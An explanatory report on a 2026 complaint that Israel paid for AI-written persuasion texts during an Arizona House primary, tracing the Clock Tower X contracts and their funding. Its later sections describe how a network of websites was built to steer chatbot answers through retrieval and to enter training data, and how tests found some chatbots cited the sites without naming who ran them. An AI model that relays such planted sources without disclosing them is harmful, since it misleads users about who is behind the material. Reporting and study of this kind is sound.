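# The 2026 complaint that Israel used AI text messages to interfere in an Arizona Democratic primary

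## The allegation, the candidates and the district

In June 2026 Noah Kai Newkirk, a candidate for the US House of Representatives, asked Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, to investigate the State of Israel for election interference. Newkirk was challenging Representative Greg Stanton in the Democratic primary for Arizona's 4th Congressional District. His complaint concerned text messages, written by artificial intelligence (AI), that argued Israel's case to American voters. The messages went out under the name Friends for Peace. The firm responsible was Clock Tower X, which is a registered agent of Israel and belongs to Brad Parscale, a former campaign manager for Donald Trump. The messages and their Israeli funding are well documented, but Newkirk's claim that Israel aimed them at this primary is an allegation.

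In a video announcing the complaint, Newkirk said Israel was funding "AI political persuasion texts that are hitting voters in our district", according to Raw Story's *Dem congressional candidate files bombshell election interference complaint with state AG* (2026). He had received some himself. He told David Dayen, the executive editor of *The American Prospect*, that they opened by asking whether he had a minute to talk about relations between the United States and Israel, and that they seemed to come from a chatbot. Dayen notes that the messages had been circulating since 2025. Newkirk connected them with elections because they seemed to him to appear more often in primaries where Israel was a major issue, but confirming that impression would require a record of which phone numbers the senders chose. Shortly before the vote, he still had not heard from the attorney general's office.

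A chatbot runs on a language model, which is software trained on a vast quantity of text to predict which words are likely to come next. To hold a text conversation, a texting company's system gives the model the sender's instructions and the messages exchanged so far, then sends the reply the model generates. It repeats this each time the recipient writes back. One system can hold thousands of these conversations at once, with each reply tailored to what the recipient has just written.

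### The primary and the district

In a primary, a party's voters choose its candidate. States hold primaries some months before the general election in November, when the winner faces the other parties' nominees. In Arizona, registered Democrats can vote in the Democratic primary, and so can voters who belong to no party if they ask for a Democratic ballot. Early voting in 2026 began on 24 June, and primary day was 21 July.

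Far fewer people vote in a primary than in a general election. Stanton received a little over 49,000 votes when he ran unopposed in the 2024 primary, and about 176,000 that November. Primary voters are typically the most engaged and partisan (Cronkite News, 2026). Since the Second World War, House incumbents seeking re-election have won 98.3 per cent of their primaries. Incumbents were doing somewhat worse than usual in 2026. By early July, five House Democrats had lost primaries, three of them to challengers from the left.

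The 4th District lies entirely within Maricopa County and takes in Tempe and parts of Phoenix, Chandler and Mesa. At the time of the primary it had 416,152 active registered voters, according to the Arizona Secretary of State's *State of Arizona Registration Report* (2026): 133,169 Republicans, 124,122 Democrats, 149,934 people listed under no recognised party, and a few thousand in small parties. Although Republicans outnumbered Democrats, the Cook Political Report, a nonpartisan forecaster, rated the seat solidly Democratic. Stanton had won it with 56 per cent of the vote in 2022 and just under 53 per cent in 2024, when his margin was 7 points.

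Newkirk thought that the Democratic nominee was bound to win in November, which would make the primary the deciding contest. The political scientists who spoke to Cronkite News doubted that Newkirk could win the primary. Alan Abramowitz of Emory University pointed out that the district's voters were far less liberal than those in the New York and Colorado seats where democratic socialists had just won, and Scot Schraufnagel of Northern Illinois University did not think the district had enough voters who would support a candidate like Newkirk. Democratic operatives took the same view in Axios' *Stanton faces progressive challenge from Newkirk in Democratic primary*. Stanton won the primary.

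### The candidates

Stanton, who was 56, is a lawyer who spent nine years on the Phoenix City Council and then served as Arizona's deputy attorney general, in the office that would later receive Newkirk's complaint. He was mayor of Phoenix from 2012 to 2018 and entered Congress in January 2019, where he sits on the Foreign Affairs Committee. Fox 10 Phoenix's *Arizona CD-4 election* (2026) reprints his campaign's claim that he has a reputation for "working across the aisle". Interest-group ratings partly support this. The League of Conservation Voters, a liberal group, gives him a career score of 97 per cent, but the conservative Institute for Legislative Analysis gave him 22 per cent in 2025, twice the average for House Democrats. No Democrat had run against him in a congressional primary before 2026. That year he was the only sitting House member from Arizona with a primary opponent, according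 to the elections encyclopaedia Ballotpedia (2026).

Newkirk, 45, came from protest movements. Our Revolution, a group that grew out of Senator Bernie Sanders's 2016 presidential campaign, endorsed him in *Kai Newkirk for Congress in Arizona's 4th District*. According to the endorsement, he worked as an organiser for the hospitality union UNITE HERE and helped found Democracy Spring, a campaign of sit-ins against the influence of money in politics. He moved to Arizona in 2018 and became co-chair of the state party's Progressive Council. He says police have arrested him more than 25 times, always for civil disobedience. In 2014 he disrupted a hearing of the US Supreme Court, apparently in protest at *Citizens United*, the 2010 ruling that freed corporations and unions to spend without limit on elections. In the autumn of 2023 police arrested him at the office of Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona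 Democrat, where he and others were demanding that Kelly push for a ceasefire in Gaza. Zeteo's *Socialist Arizona Candidate Says Israel Is Interfering in His Election* places him among the democratic socialists who were winning Democratic primaries that summer.

Newkirk entered the race 12 days before the deadline to submit 1,374 voters' signatures, and submitted more than 2,100. He told the political newsletter Arizona Agenda that friends had pressed him to run, including a leader of the district's Muslim community who had lost many relatives in Gaza. He said he had voted for Stanton every time and would do so again if Stanton won the primary. By the end of June, Stanton had raised over $2 million and Newkirk $151,000.

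### Where they differed on Israel

Israel had become a difficult subject for Democrats by then. Roll Call's *Dems split on Massie effort to zero out Israel security aid* (2026) reports a New York Times/Siena poll, published in late May, in which 74 per cent of Democratic voters opposed sending Israel more economic or military aid.

Newkirk wanted to end all military aid to Israel and impose an arms embargo. He calls Israel's war in Gaza a genocide in which the United States is complicit. In a television interview, Arizona PBS's *Congressional District 4 candidate* (2026), he said that after the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023 the United States should have stood by the victims and tried to free the hostages, but should never have given military aid to a country that was going to commit war crimes in response. He faulted Stanton for backing military aid without conditions, voting to sanction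 the International Criminal Court for its charges against Israeli leaders, and criticising President Joe Biden for holding up a shipment of 2,000-pound bombs. Stanton had also called for a ceasefire, but Newkirk thought the call was weak and late.

On 15 July, six days before primary day, the House voted on an amendment to the State Department's spending bill for fiscal 2027. Representative Thomas Massie of Kentucky, a Republican who opposes foreign aid, had proposed it. The amendment would have cut $3.3 billion in military financing and barred any of the bill's money from being "obligated or expended for Israel", as quoted in the Foundation for Middle East Peace's *Members on the Record re* (2026). It had no chance of passing, according to CBS News' *House vote to end Israel aid divides Democrats* (2026), and the House rejected it by 104 votes to 314. Democrats split almost evenly, with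 103 for, 98 against and 10 voting "present", a recorded abstention.

Stanton voted against both the amendment and the whole spending bill. He argued in a statement that the amendment would weaken America's ability to counter Iran and would end humanitarian aid, refugee resettlement and programmes that bring Israelis and Palestinians together, as well as security assistance. The rest of the statement is much less friendly to Israel's government than one would expect from Newkirk's account of him. Stanton hoped that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu would lose the coming election, supported sanctions on violent settlers and the officials who enable them, and wrote that American taxpayers should no longer subsidise Israel's defence budget. He wrote that Israel would continue to buy American weapons and would have to answer for how it used them.

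By July both candidates said they wanted the subsidy to end, but disagreed about when and how. Stanton pointed to the current security agreement, which is worth $3.8 billion a year and expires in 2028. Newkirk would have voted for the amendment and called Stanton's vote "disgraceful".

Stanton's complaint about the drafting has some merit, since the ban covered every kind of spending "for Israel" and several other Democrats objected that the Trump administration would decide which programmes that meant. But this did not oblige him to vote against the amendment. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, called it ill-conceived and still voted for it.

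Newkirk had another explanation for the vote, which was Stanton's support from AIPAC.

### AIPAC's money and Israel's money

AIPAC, the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, has lobbied since the early 1950s for a close alliance between the United States and Israel. For most of that time it did not endorse candidates. That changed ahead of the 2022 elections, when it set up two bodies to spend money on campaigns, according to Michigan Public's *AIPAC didn't always spend on campaigns* (2026).

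One of them is an ordinary political action committee, or PAC, which gives money to candidates. Federal law limits such a committee to $5,000 per candidate for each election, and the primary and general election count separately. The PAC may also pass on donors' money to candidates the donors name. Moore (2026), in *Here Is How Much AIPAC Has Given to Every Member of Congress*, counted $45.9 million that AIPAC's PAC had sent to members of Congress, their committees and other federal candidates by the end of July 2026. This was overwhelmingly money passed on from individual donors based in the United States.

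The other body, United Democracy Project, is a super PAC, which may raise unlimited sums and spend them on advertising for or against a candidate as long as it gives the candidate nothing and does not coordinate with the campaign. Together the PAC and the super PAC had spent more than $104.3 million on the 2026 elections by early August, according to Sludge's *AIPAC tops 100 million in election spending for second straight cycle* (2026).

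How much of this went to Stanton depends on whether donors' gifts are counted along with AIPAC's own. AIPAC contributed $6,000 to him directly in the 2026 cycle, Dayen reports. Newkirk called AIPAC his "top contributor", a ranking that includes gifts from AIPAC donors, and wrote that Stanton had taken "over $300K from AIPAC", a figure that appears in JTA's *Pro-Israel incumbent Greg Stanton easily wins Arizona Democratic primary for House seat*. If the larger figure is right, nearly all of it must have come from individuals, because AIPAC's PAC, limited to $5,000 an election, could have given Stanton at most $30,000 of its own money since it began. There is some basis for counting the donors' gifts, since AIPAC tells donors on its website that donation records credit both them and AIPAC, but that money did not come from AIPAC's own funds.

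More than a dozen members whom AIPAC endorsed voted for Massie's amendment, so its backing did not determine every member's vote. AIPAC then removed the option to donate to those members through its website, so a "yes" could lose a member donations. The outside group that supported Stanton in the primary was an affiliate of Leading the Future, not AIPAC's super PAC. The affiliate provided $227,000 of television and streaming advertisements and text messages. The AI industry funds Leading the Future, which has no known part in Israel's messages.

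None of this is foreign money under the law. American citizens may give to a candidate because of the candidate's views on Israel, just as they may give because of abortion or guns, and they may pool their money to do so. But federal law prohibits foreign nationals, including foreign governments, from contributing or spending money in connection with any federal, state or local election.

That ban concerns elections. A foreign government may still argue its case on policy to the American public, and hire Americans to do so. The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA) requires those it hires to register with the Justice Department, report their activities and pay, and label the material they distribute. Someone becomes a foreign agent under FARA by acting at a foreign government's request or under its direction or control. Agreeing with the government and lobbying for what it wants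 is not enough. Clock Tower X works under a contract for Israel and has registered. AIPAC, which describes itself as an American organisation of American members, has not registered.

People confuse AIPAC with the Israeli government often enough that AIPAC's defenders consider the confusion dangerous. Van Jones, a Democratic political analyst who thinks it "perfectly fine" to criticise AIPAC, says in the Michigan Public article that calling it a front for a foreign government is false and close to the old slander that Jews are not loyal Americans. Newkirk distinguished between the two when he described the messages to Dayen: "It's a foreign government—not AIPAC but Israel". But he also speculated, in remarks quoted by JTA, that the senders "may be targeting areas where AIPAC is more invested".

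## How Israel came to pay for AI persuasion in the United States, 2024 to 2026

In June 2024, two years before Newkirk's complaint, The New York Times reported that Israel was running a hidden campaign to keep Democratic members of Congress on its side. The Ministry of Diaspora Affairs was paying STOIC, an Israeli political consulting firm, $2 million for the work, according to the report. Many Democrats had begun to question military aid to Israel as civilian deaths in Gaza rose.

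STOIC's campaign relied on fake social media accounts and on websites that hid their connection with Israel. Michigan Public's *How Israel tried to use AI to covertly sway Americans about Gaza* describes some of the sites, which were probably aimed at young progressives. One rated American universities as "safe" or "unsafe" for Jewish students. Another argued against a Palestinian state in the language of left-wing protest, and a third was about the historical slave trade in East Africa, in which some slavers were Muslim. Miriyam Aouragh, an anthropologist at the University of Westminster, thought Israeli campaigns of this period were meant to break solidarity between Black Americans and Palestinians.

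FakeReporter, an Israeli group that tracks misinformation, traced the sites to STOIC. It found five sites with the same IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet, which suggested a single owner. The programmers had left the source code on a public platform. The code contained STOIC's domain name and led to a user whose name resembled that of one of the firm's founders. A week earlier, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had announced that they had removed fake accounts tied to STOIC. OpenAI said STOIC had used its tools to write articles and comments, which the fake accounts then posted.

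This is good evidence that STOIC built the sites. The link from STOIC to the Israeli government depends on the Times's reporting, and Amichai Chikli, the minister of diaspora affairs, denied the link. He accused FakeReporter of slandering Israel and its soldiers. Michael Oren, a former Israeli ambassador to the United States, called for an Israeli investigation and described the campaign as "inappropriate interference" in the politics of Israel's most important ally. According to the technology companies that looked into the campaign, few people seem to have noticed its material.

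Israel was paying for online persuasion before language models could write the posts, as they could by 2024. In 2009 an official at Israel's Foreign Ministry told an Israeli newspaper that the ministry was hiring people who knew foreign languages to defend Israel on social media, and that they would not have to disclose whom they worked for.

From 2025 Israel paid for much of its persuasion through American firms that registered under FARA and gave their contracts to the Justice Department, which publishes them online. Anyone can look up what Israel agreed to pay Clock Tower X, whereas connecting STOIC with its websites took investigation. But few people who receive a text message from Friends for Peace will think to search a government database, and reporters have found no organisation of that name. When The Wall Street Journal asked Parscale whether Friends for Peace was a real organisation,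 he replied, "What do you define as a real organization?", according to the Israeli news site Ynet's summary of the newspaper's investigation.

### Falling support and a larger budget

Israel's standing with Americans had already fallen far when it signed these contracts, and it kept falling. In March 2026 the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, found that 60 per cent of American adults had an unfavourable view of Israel. The figure had been 53 per cent a year earlier and around 40 per cent in 2022, according to bne IntelliNews' *US public opinion turns sharply against Israel and Netanyahu, Pew says* (2026).

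Democrats had been turning away from Israel for years. More recently, the Israeli government had begun to worry about Republicans, especially younger voters, as Axios' *Former Trump campaign manager registers to advocate for Israel* (2025) explains. By March 2026, 57 per cent of Republicans under 50 had an unfavourable view of Israel. Before his assassination in September 2025, Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist with a large young following, had written to the Israeli government to warn that it was "losing the information war".

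Netanyahu has a similar explanation, and said in a television interview in May 2026 that the fall in American support matched the rise of social media almost perfectly. The polling does not fit this very well. Pew Research Center's *Americans' views of the Israeli people, government have grown more negative in recent years* puts the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the Israeli people at 64 per cent in 2019, 67 per cent in 2022 and 64 per cent in 2024, when social media was already widespread. The share then dropped to 56 per cent in 2025 and 52 per cent in 2026, as the war in Gaza went on and a war with Iran began. Social media may well have spread the images and arguments that changed people's minds, but its growth alone cannot explain the timing.

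The government responded by spending far more on *hasbara* ("explaining"), the Israeli term for public diplomacy. In 2025 the Foreign Ministry received $150 million for it on top of its existing funding. That was more than 20 times the usual allotment, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel spends millions to influence US opinion, WSJ reports*. For 2026 the government set aside about $730 million, nearly five times as much as in 2025.

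These budgets are worldwide, so they do not show how much Israel spent on persuading Americans, let alone on doing it with AI. The Wall Street Journal traced at least $50 million to American firms, most of it in the Clock Tower X contract. Nick Cleveland-Stout studies foreign influence at the Quincy Institute for Responsible Statecraft, a think tank that favours a less interventionist foreign policy. He told the newspaper that Israel was still on track to spend more on influencing Americans than any other country. His comparison covers only spending that the federal government knows about, so it would understate spending by a country that hides its campaigns.

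### The contracts through Havas

Israel usually paid the American firms through Havas, an international media company based in France. Havas's German arm, in Frankfurt, signed the contracts and passed on the money.

One of the firms Israel hired this way, SKDK, had close ties to the Democratic Party. Its founders include Anita Dunn, a communications chief in the Biden White House. SKDK took a $600,000 contract with the Foreign Ministry in April 2025. In September the news site Sludge reported that the firm's plans included using bots, or automated accounts, to "flood the zone" with pro-Israel posts. SKDK denied carrying out the bot work and ended the contract.

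*Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (Shaw, 2025) reported that three American firms registered before the end of that month, with contracts worth at least $10 million in total. All three had been formed that summer, and Clock Tower X had the largest contract.

Another of the three, Show Faith by Works, had a separate contract from the one that paid for the Friends for Peace texts. It planned to spend more than $3 million on messages to Christians, using phone locations to find people who attended large churches, and said it could reach about 4 million people in the south-western United States, which includes Arizona. Its founder, Chad Schnittger, later told The Wall Street Journal that the group had changed direction and put most of the budget into a mobile museum.

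Israel has kept adding contractors. The Jerusalem Post found in Justice Department files that by the summer of 2026 Piro, a New York media company, had $1 million in work orders through Havas for research and digital content. Piro's client was Israel's government advertising agency.

### The Clock Tower X contract

Parscale had begun selling his services to Israel well before the contract. He flew there in late 2024 and told officials that companies he had built or invested in were "probably the biggest thing outside Fox News" for fighting misinformation and hatred of Jews. Clock Tower X registered as Israel's agent on 18 September 2025.

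Clock Tower X's first contract ran to the end of that year and was worth $6 million, paid in four monthly payments of $1.5 million. Clock Tower X also promised matching funds. It had to produce at least 100 original videos, graphics, recordings or articles a month, along with 5,000 variations on them. At least 80 per cent of the content was for Generation Z, roughly people born between the late 1990s and the early 2010s, on platforms such as TikTok and Instagram. The contract also covered websites meant to influence the answers of chatbots such as ChatGPT.

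The contract also required 50 million paid impressions a month, each impression being one showing of an advertisement to one person. It set their average cost at under $2 per thousand. At that price, 50 million impressions cost less than $100,000, a small part of a $1.5 million monthly fee. A harder requirement was "sentiment movement", meaning a change in the opinions of the people the campaign reached. The Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT into promoting pro-war messaging* reports that Israel was to judge the firm's performance by it.

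In a filing on 26 December 2025, Clock Tower X disclosed a larger contract, worth $9 million. By the spring of 2026 it had received more than $15 million through Havas, according to The Intercept's *Ex-Trump Campaign Chief Funneled Millions of Israeli Government Money*.

The biggest increase came in June. On 7 June, Clock Tower X (2026) filed a new agreement with the Justice Department, with a payment schedule dated 2 June. Havas was to pay $4.5 million for each month from April to October, three times the original rate. The schedule describes every payment only as "Digital Advertising".

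Israel tripled the monthly fee in the same season as the Arizona primary, and the paperwork is dated about three weeks before early voting began. That timing is one reason Newkirk's suspicion is understandable. But the new rate applied from April, before Newkirk's complaint, and the agreement was for a nationwide campaign, with no mention of Arizona, any congressional district or any election.

### What the contract was worth

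The Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that the contract was worth more than $45 million. YAC News (2026), in an article about the firm's Justice Department filings, puts it at $46.5 million. YAC News is an activist outlet that used Claude, a language model, to help research and draft the article, so its total needs checking against the filings.

The June schedule does not produce either figure by itself:

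7 × $4.5 million = $31.5 million

That leaves exactly $15 million to explain if the total is $46.5 million. The first contract's $6 million and the $9 million disclosed in December would fill the gap:

$6 million + $9 million + $31.5 million = $46.5 million

The match depends on the $9 million being entirely new money. Poulson's *Israel expanded propaganda contract with Trump's former campaign manager* and Sludge's *How Trump's Former Digital Guru Is Shaping AI Narratives About Iran* (2026) both describe the December filing as an increase from $6 million to $9 million. If they are right, only $3 million was new and the three agreements total $40.5 million, which is less than either press figure.

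The higher total still seems more likely. The Washington Examiner distinguishes the original payments of $1.5 million a month from a later lump sum of $6 million plus $3 million for advertising, which looks like a second contract for $9 million. Clock Tower X's receipts of more than $15 million are also hard to reconcile with a contract that was worth only $9 million until April. The receipts are not conclusive, because Havas may have started paying the new rate before the June paperwork, which could explain some of the difference.

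Whichever total is right, Israel agreed to pay it over 14 months, but some reports treat it as money already spent. The Jerusalem Post wrote in July that Parscale "was paid" over $45 million, when only four of the seven months in the schedule had begun. Four payments of $4.5 million plus the earlier $15 million would have come to $33 million by then, unless Havas paid in advance.

### Where the money went

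Clock Tower X passed most of what it received to other companies. Of the first $15 million or so, The Intercept traced $13 million to Republican digital firms and Parscale's associates. The largest payments it identified were these:

| Company | Amount | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| SparkFire | $6 million | AI text conversations |
| Portman Road Strategies | just under $5 million | Advertising, polling, consulting and media placement |
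| Salem Media Representatives | over $500,000 | Advertising on Salem's conservative media network |
| Three Tech | nearly $500,000 | Software development |

SparkFire's share had reached $6.5 million by mid-May, according to The Wall Street Journal. That was about two-fifths of what Clock Tower X had received by the spring. SparkFire's share matters most to Newkirk's complaint because SparkFire ran the conversations sent under the name Friends for Peace.

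Some coverage has suggested that the text messages cost more than the evidence supports. The headline on Ynet's summary of the Journal investigation attributed the whole contract to the messages, although the article also describes websites and advertising. If the full contract was worth $46.5 million, the known payments to SparkFire amount to about 14 per cent of it. The final share could be much higher, because the known payments run only to mid-May, when most of the payments at the new rate were still to come.

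Portman Road Strategies belongs to Mike Shields, a Republican strategist and former chief of staff of the Republican National Committee. He also leads Convergence Media, a campaign firm that employed 14 of the 18 people on Clock Tower X's team. During Trump's first term, Shields and Parscale regularly recommended each other to Republican candidates.

Parscale is chief strategy officer of Salem, a conservative Christian media company that broadcasts commentators such as Hugh Hewitt and Scott Jennings. The first contract called for the "integration of narrative messaging" into Salem's properties. Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, asked how a registered foreign agent could be running the country's second-largest conservative talk network. Parscale and Salem replied that they did not pay hosts to take any position on Israel and that the money had bought online advertisements. The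 Intercept's figures are consistent with the claim about advertisements, but they do not show whether Parscale had any influence on what Salem broadcast.

All this suggests a campaign designed mainly by Republicans for young conservatives, so a Democratic primary in Arizona would be an unlikely focus. But the contract's quota for Generation Z applied to content in general and does not show whose phones SparkFire contacted. Israel was also still trying to reach the American left by other means, including through a contract with the marketing company of Yoav Davis, who founded a popular Instagram page for Jewish New Yorkers and promotes Israel as a safe place for gay people.

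### The case for the campaign

In its filings, Clock Tower X gives the purpose of the work as "a nationwide campaign in the United States to combat antisemitism". Parscale says he started his effort during Joe Biden's presidency because he saw hatred of Jews increasing, "not because of any government agenda".

The June filing also includes a question about whether the work involves "political activities", which a firm must describe if it ticks "yes". Clock Tower X appears to have ticked "yes", because it filled in the description with the same sentence about antisemitism.

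Clock Tower X could tick "yes" without admitting anything that Newkirk alleges. FARA defines political activities as attempts to influence American officials or any part of the public on the country's domestic or foreign policy, or on the interests and policies of a foreign government. A campaign to keep up American support for Israel fits that definition even if it doesn't involve an election.

The stated purpose nevertheless describes much of the work poorly. Friends for Peace typically asked recipients how talks with Iran would affect global security. Other material promoted trade with Israel or the view that the war with Iran was necessary. Even someone who believes that hostility to Israel feeds hatred of Jews can regard the material on Iran as argument about policy.

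Israel's supporters told The Wall Street Journal that Israel has to respond to influence campaigns by Iran and by the pro-Palestinian movement. Parscale told the Washington Examiner that his team was correcting "demonstrably false claims by Iran" that careless news outlets had repeated, and that the facts it published were consistent with long-standing American policy. He also disputed that reporters had uncovered anything, since he had disclosed the work in his FARA filings.

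The argument about Iran has some force. If a hostile government is spreading falsehoods about Israel, it is hard to see why Israel should leave them unanswered. The argument about the pro-Palestinian movement is weaker, because campaigning for the Palestinians no more makes an American a foreign agent than donating to AIPAC does. Neither argument is a reason for Israel to respond through a group called Friends for Peace. Speaking about the STOIC affair in 2024, Achiya Schatz, who runs FakeReporter, said many Israelis felt under constant attack online and thought it reasonable to shoot back. But he said that manipulating people was undemocratic and that Israel should not copy Russia and Iran.

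Parscale has a better defence on disclosure, though critics do not think it is enough. The Washington Examiner, which criticised his websites, acknowledged that he and Israel had been more open than many foreign agents. Craig Holman, a lobbying expert at the consumer group Public Citizen, called Israel's efforts "anything but normal lobbying activity". He objected to their scale and methods, including attempts to manipulate search engines, which he had never seen a lobbying interest try.

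The Trump administration also criticized the campaign in July 2026. Vice President JD Vance, who had been leading peace talks with Iran, said on Joe Rogan's podcast that a well-funded campaign had tried to "derail the negotiation" and that influencers paid through it had attacked him. He did not name Parscale, but he referred to a *Time* magazine article about the contract. Parscale denied ever acting against the administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *Brad Parscale pushes back on Vance's claim of Israeli influence campaign*.

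Some in Israel objected that the campaign did not seem to be working. Ynet's *Israel hired Trump's former digital guru to sway MAGA over Iran deal* (2026) includes this complaint about Parscale: "He was supposed to make things better. Things have only gotten worse". Opinion of Israel did get worse while he was working for the country, but that doesn't show that his campaign had no effect, because nobody knows how far opinion would have fallen without it.

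### After October 2026

The June schedule lists no payments after October, and it is unclear whether Israel renewed the contract. On 13 October, Israel signed a $500,000 agreement with another American firm, the Virginia digital marketing company Starboard, for a 120-day "multichannel persuasion pilot", according to Shaw (2026), in *Israel Hires Trump Fundraising Vendor for 'Persuasion Pilot'*. Starboard registered as a foreign agent on 28 October, less than a week before the congressional elections.

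The money for this contract comes through LDRS Group, an influencer marketing firm in Tel Aviv, rather than through Havas. Starboard, another company with Republican connections, has worked for Trump's fundraising operation, runs conservative news sites, and sells access to a database that it says contains more than 25 million conservatives. The agreement requires Starboard to choose an audience, measure its views, and then distribute content while using polls and "sentiment analysis" to look for changes.

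The pilot costs about $125,000 a month, far less than Clock Tower X's $4.5 million. Starboard must also report a "Cost-Per-Converted-Voice", apparently the cost of changing one person's mind about Israel. If the 120 days began when the parties signed, Israel should have that figure by about 10 February 2027.

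## Websites written for chatbots to quote

Text messages were only part of what Israel bought from Clock Tower X. The first contract also called for "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". GPT stands for generative pre-trained transformer, the kind of language model behind ChatGPT. The phrase seems to mean that chatbots should answer questions about Israel roughly as Israel would.

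Parscale confirmed to the Washington Examiner that he was using websites to influence chatbots and search engines. He defended this as "ethical and critical", saying people now learn so much from AI systems that the information in them should be accurate.

Human readers hardly mattered to the plan. *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots*, an investigation by Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute, reported that most of the sites had a few hundred visitors a month. Drop Site News published it on 28 July 2026, a week after the Arizona primary.

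### Training and retrieval

Content from a web page can appear in a chatbot's answer either through the model's training or through a search the chatbot runs when someone asks a question.

Before releasing a model, the developer trains it by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to fit a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. The model does not keep the pages to look up later, and what it learns from each page is mixed with what it learns from the others. A chatbot can therefore repeat a claim without being able to show where it came from. "You won't be able to fact-check it," Cleveland-Stout told The Guardian (*Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel*, 2026). He considers training the more worrying of the two routes.

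Retrieval happens after the user types a question. NoonPost's *How does Israeli propaganda creep into AI answers about Gaza?* (2026) describes the steps, based on the companies' documentation. ChatGPT can turn the question into one or more queries, send them to search providers, go through the results and search again if needed. The model then writes its answer, usually with links, using text that includes passages from the pages it selected. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot work similarly, and Perplexity is built around searching the web.

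OpenAI uses separate crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, for ChatGPT's searches and for gathering training data. A site's owner can allow the search crawler and block the training one.

A company can block a website from its chatbot's searches as soon as it learns of the problem. But once a model has been trained on the site's material, the only way to undo the influence is to retrain it at great expense, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), a study of Russian and Chinese propaganda by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab.

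### What Parscale's team built

Parscale's team explained its method in Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign*. Market Brew, which models search engines and AI systems and in which Parscale's firm invests, did much of the work. The team created nine websites, then built an imitation AI platform to test whether it would pick up their content. The pages most likely to be picked up had solid sources, a factual tone and a tight structure.

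Scott Stouffer, Market Brew's founder, told Axios that nobody can persuade an AI system directly. He said a publisher can instead organise and source its information so that a chatbot is more likely to retrieve it, which makes the publisher's facts "eligible to be part of" the conversation. This describes retrieval well, and it is a more modest aim than the "framing results" in the contract.

Ordinary businesses pay for the same service, under the name generative engine optimisation. NoonPost cites a paper, first released in 2023, that tested about 10,000 queries and found that adding citations, statistics and quotations to a page could make it up to 40 per cent more visible in AI answers. The gain on Perplexity was 37 per cent. These figures measure how prominently a source features in an answer, not whether the answer agrees with it.

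Poulson found nine brands in the network from Clock Tower X's filings, one of them a video channel, while the Washington Examiner counted at least 11 websites. Each site has its own name and design and looks at first like an independent organisation, but a FARA label at the foot of the page names Clock Tower X and the State of Israel.

Allyvia, which promotes the military and economic alliance, is a good example of the method. Its article *A Strategic Power Move* (2026) says the United States is building a nuclear power station in Israel to supply data centres. The article has a numbered table of contents, five one-sentence "key takeaways" and short sections with plain headings. A search system could quote almost any of those sentences on its own. The article reads like a policy briefing, but it concludes that the project shows "what a true alliance looks like".

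Fact Signal presents itself as a fact-checking site and disputes criticism of Israel. Justorium, which covers law, published an article in January 2026 alleging coordinated bias in Wikipedia's pages on Israel and Gaza. Wikipedia would be an obvious target for anyone trying to change what chatbots say, because they draw on it heavily.

Some of the material did not keep to the factual tone. Feeding You Fiction has a skull in its logo and relies on videos. Sludge reported that within days of the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in late February 2026, the network published articles saying Iranians had "celebrated them" and tying anti-war protesters to funding networks linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

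### Tests of the chatbots

Parscale's team told Axios that popular AI systems were already using information from the sites, but declined to provide data. When Axios asked ChatGPT about Israel and Hamas, using language taken from one of the sites, ChatGPT cited none of them. Using that language should have made a citation more likely, so the result counts against the team's claim, though it was only one search on one chatbot.

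The Washington Examiner tried ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude and could not get any of them to cite the network. It did not say how many prompts it used. Anthropic, which makes Claude, told the newspaper that Claude relies on outside services to search the web, so its results can change from one moment to the next. The company also said it regularly reviews cases in which Claude has shown users poor sources.

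Drop Site News got a different result. It asked Perplexity whether the United States would benefit from closer military ties with Israel. The whole reply was "Yes", and the first source listed was Allyvia. When Drop Site asked about the benefits of technological cooperation between the two countries, Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini each used sites from the network as sources.

The findings may differ because neither of the earlier tests included Perplexity or Copilot, and because the sites had been publishing for longer by July. Together, the tests show that some chatbots cited the sites in answer to some questions.

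They do not show how often this happened or what difference it made. Perplexity might have answered "Yes" even if Allyvia had never existed, especially since it was asked a yes-or-no question. NoonPost suggests a better test, which is to ask the same question many times under the same conditions, first with the site available and then with it blocked, and compare the answers. No one has published such a test of Clock Tower X's sites.

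Drop Site News also checked whether chatbots would tell users who was behind a site, by asking for the latest news from Paxpoint, which presents Israel as committed to peace. In a separate set of questions, it looked for signs that the chatbots already knew the network's material without searching for it. The results, as Drop Site News and NoonPost give them, were:

| Chatbot | Identified Paxpoint as an Israeli operation | Signs of the network's material without a visible search |
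|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | No | In some tests |
| Copilot | No | Stronger |
| Gemini | Yes | Stronger |
| ChatGPT | Yes | None |
| Claude | Yes | None |

The failure to identify Paxpoint weakens the defence that Clock Tower X discloses everything. Visitors to the site can see the FARA label, but a person who reads only a chatbot's summary may never see it.

### Did the sites enter the training data?

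Drop Site News said in its headline that Israel was paying to "train" chatbots and that the effort was working. Responsible Statecraft went further in *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026), reporting that Drop Site News had found Copilot and Gemini, in particular, "had been successfully trained" on the sites. Responsible Statecraft belongs to the Quincy Institute, where Cleveland-Stout works, so its account is not independent confirmation.

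The evidence comes partly from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use as training data. Drop Site News found 912 captures of the network's pages between January and June 2026, led by Paxpoint with 220 and Allyvia with 158. The Guardian found another 294 captures, from seven sites, in July's crawl. That was almost double the monthly average for the previous six months, so the network's presence may have been growing.

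The network still made up a minute share of Common Crawl's data. Common Crawl collected 2.17 billion pages in September 2026. If each monthly crawl from January to June held about two billion, the network accounted for roughly one capture in 13 million. In *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots*, Cleveland-Stout accepts that this is "a drop in the bucket", but points to research suggesting that very few documents can manipulate a model.

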